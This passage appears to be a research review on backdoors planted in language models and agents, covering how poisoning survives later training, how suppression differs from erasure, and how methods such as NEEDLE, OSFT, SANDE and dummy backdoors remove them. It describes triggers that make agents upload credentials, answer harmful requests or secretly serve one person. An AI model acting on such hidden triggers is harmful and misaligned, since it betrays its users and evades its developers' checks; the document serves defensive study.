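| 1.7 billion parameters, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, unusual punctuation | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor far more effective. According to the paper, a freshly pretrained model doesn't know the agent's conversation format, so it can't yet act on what it has learned about the trigger. Fine-tuning teaches it the format, and the behaviour then appears. The average was 30.2%, but individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so a developer who tested a low-scoring run after pretraining could have concluded that the poison had failed.

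Single attempts succeeded less often. After reinforcement learning, the larger model produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts with the file path trigger and 1.8% with the punctuation trigger. Clean models never produced the command, so even the 1.8% is due to the poisoning.

Given these results, the stage of poisoning is a weak explanation on its own. The backdoor was stronger in larger models, which supports the idea that capability matters. The amount of poison also mattered for this harder behaviour. In single runs with the punctuation trigger, the share of prompts with at least one success fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. The share was 1.4% at 0.0005%, but this slight rise is probably noise.

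The style of the poisoned documents made an even bigger difference. With another style, the same file-path trigger reached only 3.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model, although the poison rate and later training were the same. So Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak result may depend partly on how they presented the behaviour, and it doesn't show that safety training removes every jailbreak backdoor planted in pretraining. Separating the explanations would require planting the same behaviour at both stages in copies of one capable model.

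### How quickly clean training weakens a trigger

Souly and colleagues took the Pythia model they had trained to switch to German and continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly.

How quickly a backdoor weakened during clean training depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed poisoned data into the earlier training. The three mixtures they compared varied in how often a batch contained poisoned data and how much it contained. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so which backdoor is more persistent can depend on the length of the clean training. With only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind of mixing makes a backdoor last longest.

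In a related run, they trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five batches of poisoned text and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same number of percentage points. In an invented example, a rate that fell from 90% to 70% between the 10th and 100th clean steps would reach 50% at the 1,000th and 30% at the 10,000th. The real curve might bend later, but this pattern shows why a fast early drop is a poor guide to how soon a backdoor will be gone.

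Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples first, then on 100,000 harmless ones. The harmless examples cut the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor to almost zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They contained no harmful requests, so they removed the backdoor behaviour without directly contradicting it, which couldn't happen in the small model.

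Training that directly opposes the behaviour works much faster. In their language experiments, Souly and colleagues used German replies as a stand-in for harmful output, so they simulated safety training with German questions answered in English. The examples did not need to contain the trigger. In backdoored versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the model had first received ordinary instruction training.

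This seems to conflict with the persistent gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' chatbots. Those models were poisoned throughout pretraining, whereas Pythia was poisoned in a short burst, which may have produced a shallower backdoor. The simulated safety training also taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor could do that only by luck, or because the attacker chose a behaviour that safety training already covers, such as answering harmful requests.

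### Software agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) follows a backdoor through the training of software-engineering agents. In the paper's scenario, an attacker supplies a model and an unsuspecting developer turns it into an agent that fixes bugs. A comment in the code the agent reads triggers the backdoor and makes the agent upload a file of credentials.

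The developer first fine-tunes the model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean records of successful work, then trains it with reinforcement learning that rewards fixing bugs in real software. Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 100 triggered prompts. No task used to plant the backdoor appeared in the developer's training or in the test. An earlier version of the experiment, shown in the last two rows, allowed some overlap.

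| Model | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion parameters, overlapping tasks | 100% | 49% | 55% |
| 7 billion parameters, overlapping tasks | 100% | 40% | 44% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it further. The agents uploaded the credentials on none of the 100 matching prompts without the trigger. The remaining rate of 7% is still useful to an attacker who can put the comment in many places. If the outcomes were independent, ten triggered tasks would give about an even chance of at least one theft.

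The overlap between tasks may have made the test prompts more like those used to plant the backdoor. Whatever the reason, the same procedure left two to six times as much of the backdoor, so the low figures in the first three rows shouldn't be taken as typical of fine-tuning.

A first-order approximation helps explain the fall during fine-tuning. Let *L* be the backdoor loss, which is high when the model considers the malicious command unlikely after the trigger. Let *g*<sub>b</sub> be the gradient of that loss and *g*<sub>c</sub> the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one clean update with learning rate η,

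new *L* ≈ old *L* − η (*g*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub>)

If the two gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero and the update does not change the backdoor, as in the small model. If the product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. Zhan and colleagues measured a negative product in all three backdoored models, using separate clean data, which is consistent with the decline they saw. The approximation covers only one small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

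There are two likely reasons why reinforcement learning removed so little. First, it rewards or discourages only what the agent does, and an agent that never meets the trigger is unlikely to try the malicious command. Second, the developer's reinforcement learning ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, and at one hundredth of the learning rate, so it probably changed the weights much less. The second reason applies less to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where the backdoor survived reinforcement learning at half the fine-tuning learning rate.

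In some tests, the trigger worked more often after reinforcement learning. When the trigger came at the first possible point in the agent's work, its success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, though with only 100 prompts this could be chance. In the earlier experiment with overlapping tasks, the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70%. That rise is harder to attribute to chance, but Zhan and colleagues say it isn't settled what causes such rises or whether they can be reproduced.

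More fine-tuning helped much only when the data changed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the backdoor's success rate from 20% to 17%. When training resumed from a point near the end of that run, 800 updates on the same records left the rate at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new records lowered it to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at other tasks, and training on them lasted longer, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. Zhan and colleagues didn't check whether the agent could still do its job afterwards.

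The largest model is the least realistic case, because planting the backdoor reduced the share of problems it solved on a standard software benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who knew the original model's abilities would probably have rejected the damaged one. But a backdoor can survive later training much more often than the table suggests if the attacker prepares the model to withstand it. Zhan and colleagues' strengthened backdoor still worked 74% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

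### Suppression and erasure

When a trigger stops working after further training, the training may have destroyed the link between the trigger and the behaviour (erasure), or it may have left the link in place and made the behaviour less likely for some other reason (suppression). Both can give the same attack success rate.

In the small model, σ(*c* + *v t*), further training can reduce German replies by lowering either the trigger's weight *v* or the contribution *c* of everything else.

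| State of the model | *c* | *v* | German with the trigger | German without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | −5 | 10 | 99% | 0.7% |
| Suppressed | −13 | 10 | 5% | 0.0002% |
| Mostly erased | −5 | 2 | 5% | 0.7% |

A tester who counts German replies to triggered prompts would give the last two models the same score. Suppose a company then fine-tunes both for customers in Austria, which raises *c* by 8. Both models now reply in German to 99% of triggered prompts. The mostly erased model also replies in German to 95% of other prompts, as the company presumably wanted. The suppressed model does so for only 0.7% of other prompts, so its original backdoor has returned without any new poisoned data.

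Souly and colleagues' simulated safety training may well have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. It trained the model to answer in English whatever the prompt, which lowers *c*, but its examples provided no training signal to change *v*. The near-zero success rate therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor is gone. Zhang and colleagues' results give a different reason for caution, because their jailbreak trigger still strongly affected the output after the planted behaviour had disappeared.

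If the tester knows the trigger and the planted response, one fairly direct test is to compare the response's probability with and without the trigger. This works even when the response is too unlikely to appear in practice, because the tester can read both probabilities from the model's output values. In the suppressed model above, the trigger still multiplies the odds of a German reply by about 22,000. In the mostly erased model, it multiplies them by about 7, and after complete erasure it would make no difference.

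Another approach is to see how easily the backdoor comes back. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a defence can achieve a very low attack success rate without eliminating the backdoor, and uses brief retraining to check. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that handles both images and text. After treating the model with several defences, the researchers gave it between 10 and 500 new poisoned examples. With two existing defences that prune the network by removing parts of it, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. With the paper's own method, the success rate rose much more slowly. The paper concludes that pruning had only suppressed the backdoor.

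That conclusion needs a comparison with a model that never had a backdoor. Tan and colleagues found that fifty examples can be enough to create a new backdoor that triggers the one-word reply "Sure", so fast relearning alone is weak evidence that anything remained. A better test would give a clean copy of the model the same further training, then train both it and the formerly backdoored copy on the same small set of poisoned examples. If the formerly backdoored copy learns much faster, it probably kept part of the old connection. If the two learn at the same speed, erasure is more plausible, although a defence that makes any new backdoor harder to learn could hide a difference.

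Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained tool-using agents to write a set phrase when a trigger appeared and then do something harmful, such as transfer money. After further training to acknowledge a known trigger but refuse the action, three models still wrote the phrase in every triggered response but almost never took the action. The researchers had trained for exactly this combination, so the result shows that a model can still recognize a trigger after it stops acting on it, but not that this usually happens.

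A trigger can also begin to cause a different action. When Huang and colleagues added a second backdoor to an agent that already had one, the first trigger sometimes set off the second backdoor's harmful action. A tester who checked only for the original action would record a success rate of zero and miss a working backdoor.

After removing one agent's harmful behaviour, they also examined it with a method that translates a layer's internal values into the words those values make more likely. The original trigger, a network address, now led to a normal answer, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some layers. These words may be a trace of the old backdoor, but their presence alone doesn't establish that the agent still recognises the trigger, because similar words had also ranked highly before the treatment for a harmless address that didn't activate the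 backdoor.

All of these tests require a known trigger, which an unsuspecting developer doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately include harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and test them after all training is finished. Developers could also test them after every stage and compare the results with those from a model that never saw the poison. That would measure what their own training removes, at least for backdoors that resemble the planted ones.

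## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

### Why a known trigger is the easy case

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model on ordinary prompts that contain it, paired with correct responses. For the German-switching model, each example would be an English question containing "velm-40" with an English answer. In the small model from earlier sections, such an example has *t* = 1 and *y* = 0, so its gradient on the trigger's weight is *p*. This is close to 1 while the trigger still works, so training lowers the weight directly. If each example lowers *v* by 0.1 × *p*, about 60 of them cut the success rate from 99% to 50%, and about 270 cut it to 5%.

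Li, Chen and colleagues call this method overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) in *Simulate and Eliminate*. They decided against training the model to avoid the whole bad response, because a good answer may follow the attacker's text and would also become less likely.

Training against the bad response has another drawback in classifiers. Suppose a news classifier labels every story that contains the trigger as sports. Training may lower the probability of "sports" from 97% to 1%, but it doesn't direct the other 96 percentage points to the right category. If they all went to "business", the attack success rate would be almost zero, but the trigger would still determine the label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) call this problem trigger shifting in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. They look for it by comparing the model's accuracy on triggered text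 with that of a model retrained without the poisoned data.

### Subtracting a direction from the weights

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* describes a way to use a known trigger without any training. The method, NEEDLE, finds a direction in the model's internal values that corresponds to the backdoor, then edits the weights so that they can't write anything along it. It has four steps:

1. Run the backdoored model on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and record the residual stream in every layer while the model responds.
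2. In each layer, average the triggered values and the ordinary values separately, and subtract the ordinary average from the triggered one.
3. Remove any part of this difference that lies along the ordinary average, and scale what remains to length 1. This is the backdoor direction, *b*.
4. Take each weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream and subtract the part of it that lies along *b*.

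The simplest version of the last step is

*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

where *b*ᵀ*W* measures how much each column of *W* writes along *b*. After the edit, *b*ᵀ*W*′ is zero.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, *b* is (0.6, 0.8), and one column of *W* is (2, 1). The column's component along *b* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2*b*, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along *b* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

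This version can damage behaviour that the developer wants to keep. The edit cuts the first number from 2 to 0.8, and that number may have helped the model refuse harmful requests. In a test on Gemma 3, the simple version lowered one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose by 14 percentage points.

NEEDLE therefore estimates four directions linked to refusal, puts them in a matrix *R*, and subtracts only along the part of *b* that lies outside them:

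*u* = *b* − *R*(*R*ᵀ*b*)

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

In the example, *R* is the single direction (1, 0), so *u* is (0, 0.8) and ‖*u*‖² is 0.64. The edit subtracts (0, 2.5) and leaves (2, −1.5). This again makes the component along *b* zero, but keeps the number used for refusals at 2. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects for the effect of each edit on later layers. In the same Gemma test, the full method cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% and the rise in harmful responses to about 6 points.

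Protecting refusals makes the edit larger. Here, the column moved by 2.5 instead of 2. The closer *b* is to the refusal directions, the shorter *u* becomes and the more the weights have to change. If *b* lay entirely within those directions, *u* would be zero and the formula would fail.

The researchers tested NEEDLE on 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They planted backdoors that make the model insult the user, refuse harmless requests, or insert a fake secret key into code. Each had one of two fixed triggers, "BadMagic" or a line giving the current year. They compared NEEDLE with OSFT and with three methods that don't use the trigger:

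- SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on clean examples.
- CROW is the layer-smoothing method that Das and colleagues also tested.
- BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model and compares the resulting weight changes to find suspicious parts. It suppresses those parts and then fine-tunes the model.

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the two triggers.

| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | NEEDLE | OSFT | SFT | CROW | BD-VAX |
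|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, insults | 100% | 1.8% | 0% | 11.3% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3, refusals | 100% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 100% | 13.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3, code | 98.5% | 0% | 87.8% | 96.5% | 1.3% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3, insults | 100% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3, refusals | 98.3% | 13.5% | 0.5% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3, code | 99.0% | 0% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 53.5% |

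After NEEDLE, the six backdoors still worked an average of 1.7% of the time on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, compared with about 29% and 30% after OSFT. OSFT's averages are high entirely because of the code backdoor, which the test gave it little chance to remove. That backdoor needs a request for code as well as the trigger, but for OSFT the researchers trained the model on general instructions with the trigger added. The model probably answered most of these correctly already, so it had little to learn from them. NEEDLE, by contrast, estimated its direction from coding prompts. OSFT might have done much better with coding requests that contained the trigger, so a developer may need to know every condition of a backdoor, not only its trigger string.

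For the other two behaviours, OSFT left the backdoor with a lower success rate than NEEDLE did in seven of eight cases. But in the models with the refusal backdoor, OSFT raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. NEEDLE did worst on this backdoor, as the formula would suggest, because a direction that makes a model refuse harmless requests overlaps heavily with the directions NEEDLE protects.

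NEEDLE lowered the models' average score on ordinary benchmarks by less than 1%, while CROW lowered Gemma's by about 15%. NEEDLE also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 0.5% and 5% in single tests on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and on two models whose backdoors came from full fine-tuning instead of an adapter.

NEEDLE may suppress a backdoor without fully erasing it. It edits layers 12 to 34, but Lasnier and colleagues found that the Gaperon models detect their triggers in the first quarter of their layers. If other models do the same, an edited model could still detect the trigger. Editing the early layers as well removed one Gemma backdoor completely but lowered the model's benchmark score by about 4%. The NEEDLE researchers leave to future work whether a model can relearn a removed backdoor.

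### Substitutes for the missing trigger

Without the trigger, a developer can't write OSFT's examples or measure NEEDLE's direction. A scanner might recover a string that activates the backdoor, but nobody has tested how well NEEDLE performs with an approximate trigger. Other methods instead use something else the developer may have, such as an example of the bad response or the poisoned training data.

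SANDE, a method by Li, Chen and colleagues, starts from the bad response. It puts a "parrot prompt" in front of ordinary questions. This prompt is a series of adjustable lists of numbers that take the place of tokens and don't have to correspond to any words. The developer keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the parrot prompt until it makes the model produce the attacker's response. They then fix the parrot prompt and train the model to answer correctly despite it, as OSFT does with a real trigger.

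One version of SANDE needs only the first token of the bad response. The paper presents this as removal without any information, but somebody must still have noticed part of that response. A person could plausibly notice "You are stupid", the response used in the paper's experiments on Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, but is much less likely to notice an occasional weakness in code. The paper also assumes that the attacker's text always comes at the start of the response.

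They report that SANDE removes the backdoor with minimal harm to the model's abilities. It might work less well on a backdoor that suppresses refusals. A clean model is unlikely to insult its user, so the planted connection is probably the easiest way for the parrot prompt to produce an insult. But many prompts can make a model answer a harmful request, and Hughes and colleagues' gradient searches found generic jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. If a parrot prompt did the same, training against it might leave the backdoor in place.

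Chapagain and colleagues start from the poisoned training data and a set of clean examples. They first group the training examples by the classifier's internal values, since poisoned examples tend to form a small, tight cluster. They take the words, phrases or sentence structure typical of that cluster as the likely trigger, then train the classifier to give the same answer, and have similar internal values, with and without it.

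Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities for a clean text and its probabilities for the same text with the trigger. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If it is at most ε, adding the trigger changes each label's probability by at most √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the change to 10 percentage points. Because this limit applies to every label, it addresses trigger shifting directly, but only for triggers and texts on which training achieves a low divergence.

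Chapagain and colleagues tested 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. In 30 of them, the method brought accuracy on triggered text closer to that of a cleanly retrained model than the best rival method did. On film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, it brought Llama 2's accuracy within 0.4 points of the clean model's, while the best rival left a gap of 12.1 points.

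With the same kind of trigger on news stories, Mistral remained about 32 points below the clean model and still gave the attacker's label to 69% of stories from other categories. The researchers didn't measure how accurately the method had identified the trigger, so either the identification or the retraining could be at fault. All the models were classifiers, and making a chat model's open-ended answers independent of a trigger may be harder.

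### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A developer can also plant a backdoor of their own, remove it, and hope that any unknown ones disappear too. Forethought raises this as a question in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from January about future AI systems that could do expert-level AI research. An attacker might give such a system a password that makes it secretly work for one person. The defender doesn't know the password but has the advantage of acting last. Forethought suggests training in ten other passwords, training them out again, and testing whether the attacker's password stops working too. It also suggests training in a master password that overrides the others and putting it in the prompt whenever the model is in use.

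*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (January 2026) proposes a related method, MB-Defense, for instruction-following models. The defender adds their own poisoned examples during training, aiming to merge the attacker's triggers and their own into one internal representation. Further training then breaks that representation. The method doesn't require knowledge of the attack pattern, but it depends on the two backdoors merging, so an attacker's backdoor that stayed separate might well survive.

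*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, from June 2026, examines how much backdoors that cause the same behaviour already have in common. The researchers planted pairs of backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. For each trigger, they measured the average change it caused in the model's internal values when added to a prompt. They then compared these changes using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two strings or two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a string paired with a style or a sentence structure.

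The similarity could reflect similar answers, so the researchers compared the two planted triggers with a jailbreak string found by automated search. Even when all three produced nearly the same answer, the planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. This comparison covered only 16 prompts.

In the main test, the defender receives a backdoored model and knows that the attacker wants it to answer harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with the same effect, using "BadMagic" as its trigger, and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". This takes a few hundred examples, including harmful answers used to plant the dummy backdoor. The table shows how often the unknown trigger worked before and after both steps.

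| Unknown trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| String of random letters | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left the same three backdoors working 58%, 88% and 24% of the time. CROW left all three working more than 75% of the time. Llama and Qwen scored about as well on a chat test afterwards as before, but Mistral lost 0.4 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Each result comes from one run and 99 test prompts.

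These comparisons can't show whether planting the dummy was necessary. In the Llama model with the random-letter trigger, "BadMagic" already worked 33% of the time before it was planted, so refusal examples containing an odd word might have weakened the random-letter backdoor by themselves. A useful control would be to give the model the same refusal examples without planting the dummy first. But the drop for the Shakespearean style is harder to explain this way, because a style contains no odd string and "BadMagic" worked only 9% of the time in that model before it was planted.

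### When removal carries over

Removing the dummy backdoor mostly failed to remove the unknown one when the two had different purposes. In one experiment, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* used a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but did not change it on Mistral.

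A version of the small model helps to explain this. Suppose each trigger changes the model's internal values along a direction of length 1, *a*<sub>d</sub> for the dummy and *a*<sub>u</sub> for the unknown trigger. The planted behaviour depends on that change through a list of weights, *v*:

*p* = σ(*c* + *v* · *a*)

Training on the dummy trigger with correct responses moves *v* to *v* − *k a*<sub>d</sub>. The unknown trigger's contribution then falls by *k* times the cosine similarity between the two directions. Suppose *c* is −5, both triggers contribute 10 at first, and training continues until the dummy contributes nothing, so *k* is 10.

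| Similarity between the two triggers | Success of the unknown trigger afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 88% |
| 0 | 99% |

Moderate similarity is enough to remove most of the unknown backdoor, but the backdoor survives in most cases when similarity is below about 0.5. If the two backdoors cause different behaviours, each behaviour has its own weights, and training on one behaviour may hardly change the weights for the other.

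Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this on a wider range of behaviours. They studied eight backdoors in four classes:

- switching to French or German
- writing about a positive or negative situation
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in capitals or in lowercase

They planted all eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models by continuing pretraining on text that contained the triggers, each made of three unusual words. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which the original passage continued after the trigger. A control run on clean text left the backdoors intact, so the trigger examples caused any weakening of the other backdoors.

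In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also removed the French one, but removing "BOB" left it almost unchanged. Most of these effects worked in both directions. The exceptions were the fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE", which were hardly affected by removing backdoors from other classes, although removing these two weakened some of the others.

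Removal can therefore carry over between different behaviours, which seems to contradict the failed experiment with the insult dummy. That dummy planted a fixed sentence, "You are stupid", and the results for "BOB" suggest that fixed sentences may make poor dummies when the unknown backdoor does something else. Bouger and colleagues also gave all eight triggers the same form, so removing one could teach the model to ignore three unusual words in a row. When they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one.

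To explain the pattern, they measured how much each attention head and feed-forward block changed during a removal. For a given trigger, they compared the changes caused by removing another backdoor with those caused by removing the trigger's own:

distance = Σ |*change when removing another backdoor* − *change when removing this one*|

The sum covers every head and block, and each change is averaged over prompts that contain the trigger. The trigger worked less often when the distance was smaller. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between distance and success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a higher success rate. The success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply, much as in the table above.

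The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks. Once a trigger stops switching the output to French, the model continues in English, so its internal values should resemble those of any other model in which that trigger no longer works. Calculating the distance also requires the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know it can't use the distance to check whether the backdoor is gone.

### The methods compared

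All the methods in this table need some clean data, but none needs a clean copy of the model. The rows for OSFT, CROW and BD-VAX use results from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*.

| Method | What the defender must know or have | Models | Triggers tested | Attack success, before and after | Cost to ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFT | The trigger | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B | Fixed word, year line | 99% → about 30% | None on average |
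| NEEDLE | The trigger, and examples of refusals | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B | Fixed word, year line | 99% → 2–5% | Under 1% |
| CROW | Clean data only | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B | Fixed word, year line | 99% → 5% on Gemma, 63% on Qwen | 15% on Gemma, 4% on Qwen |
| BD-VAX | Clean data and artificial backdoors | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B | Fixed word, year line | 99% → 38% on Gemma, 28% on Qwen | None on average |
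| SANDE | All or part of the bad response | Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 4B | Year phrase | Effective, according to the paper | Minimal, according to the paper |
| Trigger-invariant training | The poisoned training data | Five text classifiers | Words, phrase, sentence structure | Triggered accuracy 0.04 to 32 points from a clean model's | Small, according to the paper |
| Dummy backdoor | The planted behaviour, with examples | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | String, style, sentence structure | 55–93% → 0–7% | Up to 0.6 points out of 10 |
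| Removing one of several backdoors | One trigger | Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, 1B to 8B | Short phrases, emojis | From almost complete removal to no effect | About a point or less on most benchmarks |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers planted different behaviours and often used different models. CROW, for example, nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma, but it left most of them in Qwen3 and barely affected those in Llama 3.1.

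None of the tests used a contextual trigger, and even the year triggers were fixed lines of text. The closest cases were triggers based on style or sentence structure, and the dummy method removed those backdoors even though its own trigger was a string. This is some reason to think it could also remove a backdoor triggered by a topic, if the defender knows the planted behaviour.

Only Bouger and colleagues included backdoors from a model's original pretraining. They started with the Gaperon models, which already had French and German triggers, and added backdoors from the other three classes. Removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the added lowercase backdoor weakened both. Adding a backdoor and then removing it is close to what a defender would do with a downloaded model, but only the lowercase backdoor clearly weakened the original ones when removed.

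Nobody has yet tested these methods against an attacker who knows the defence. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* points out that such an attacker could try to build a backdoor that changes the model's internal values in a different way from the dummy. This would be difficult without seeing the dummy, which the defender can choose after receiving the model. The attacker would probably find it easier to choose a behaviour that the defender hasn't thought to plant. The defender could plant dummies for many behaviours, but that would take more training and might damage the model, and nobody could list everything a chat model can do.
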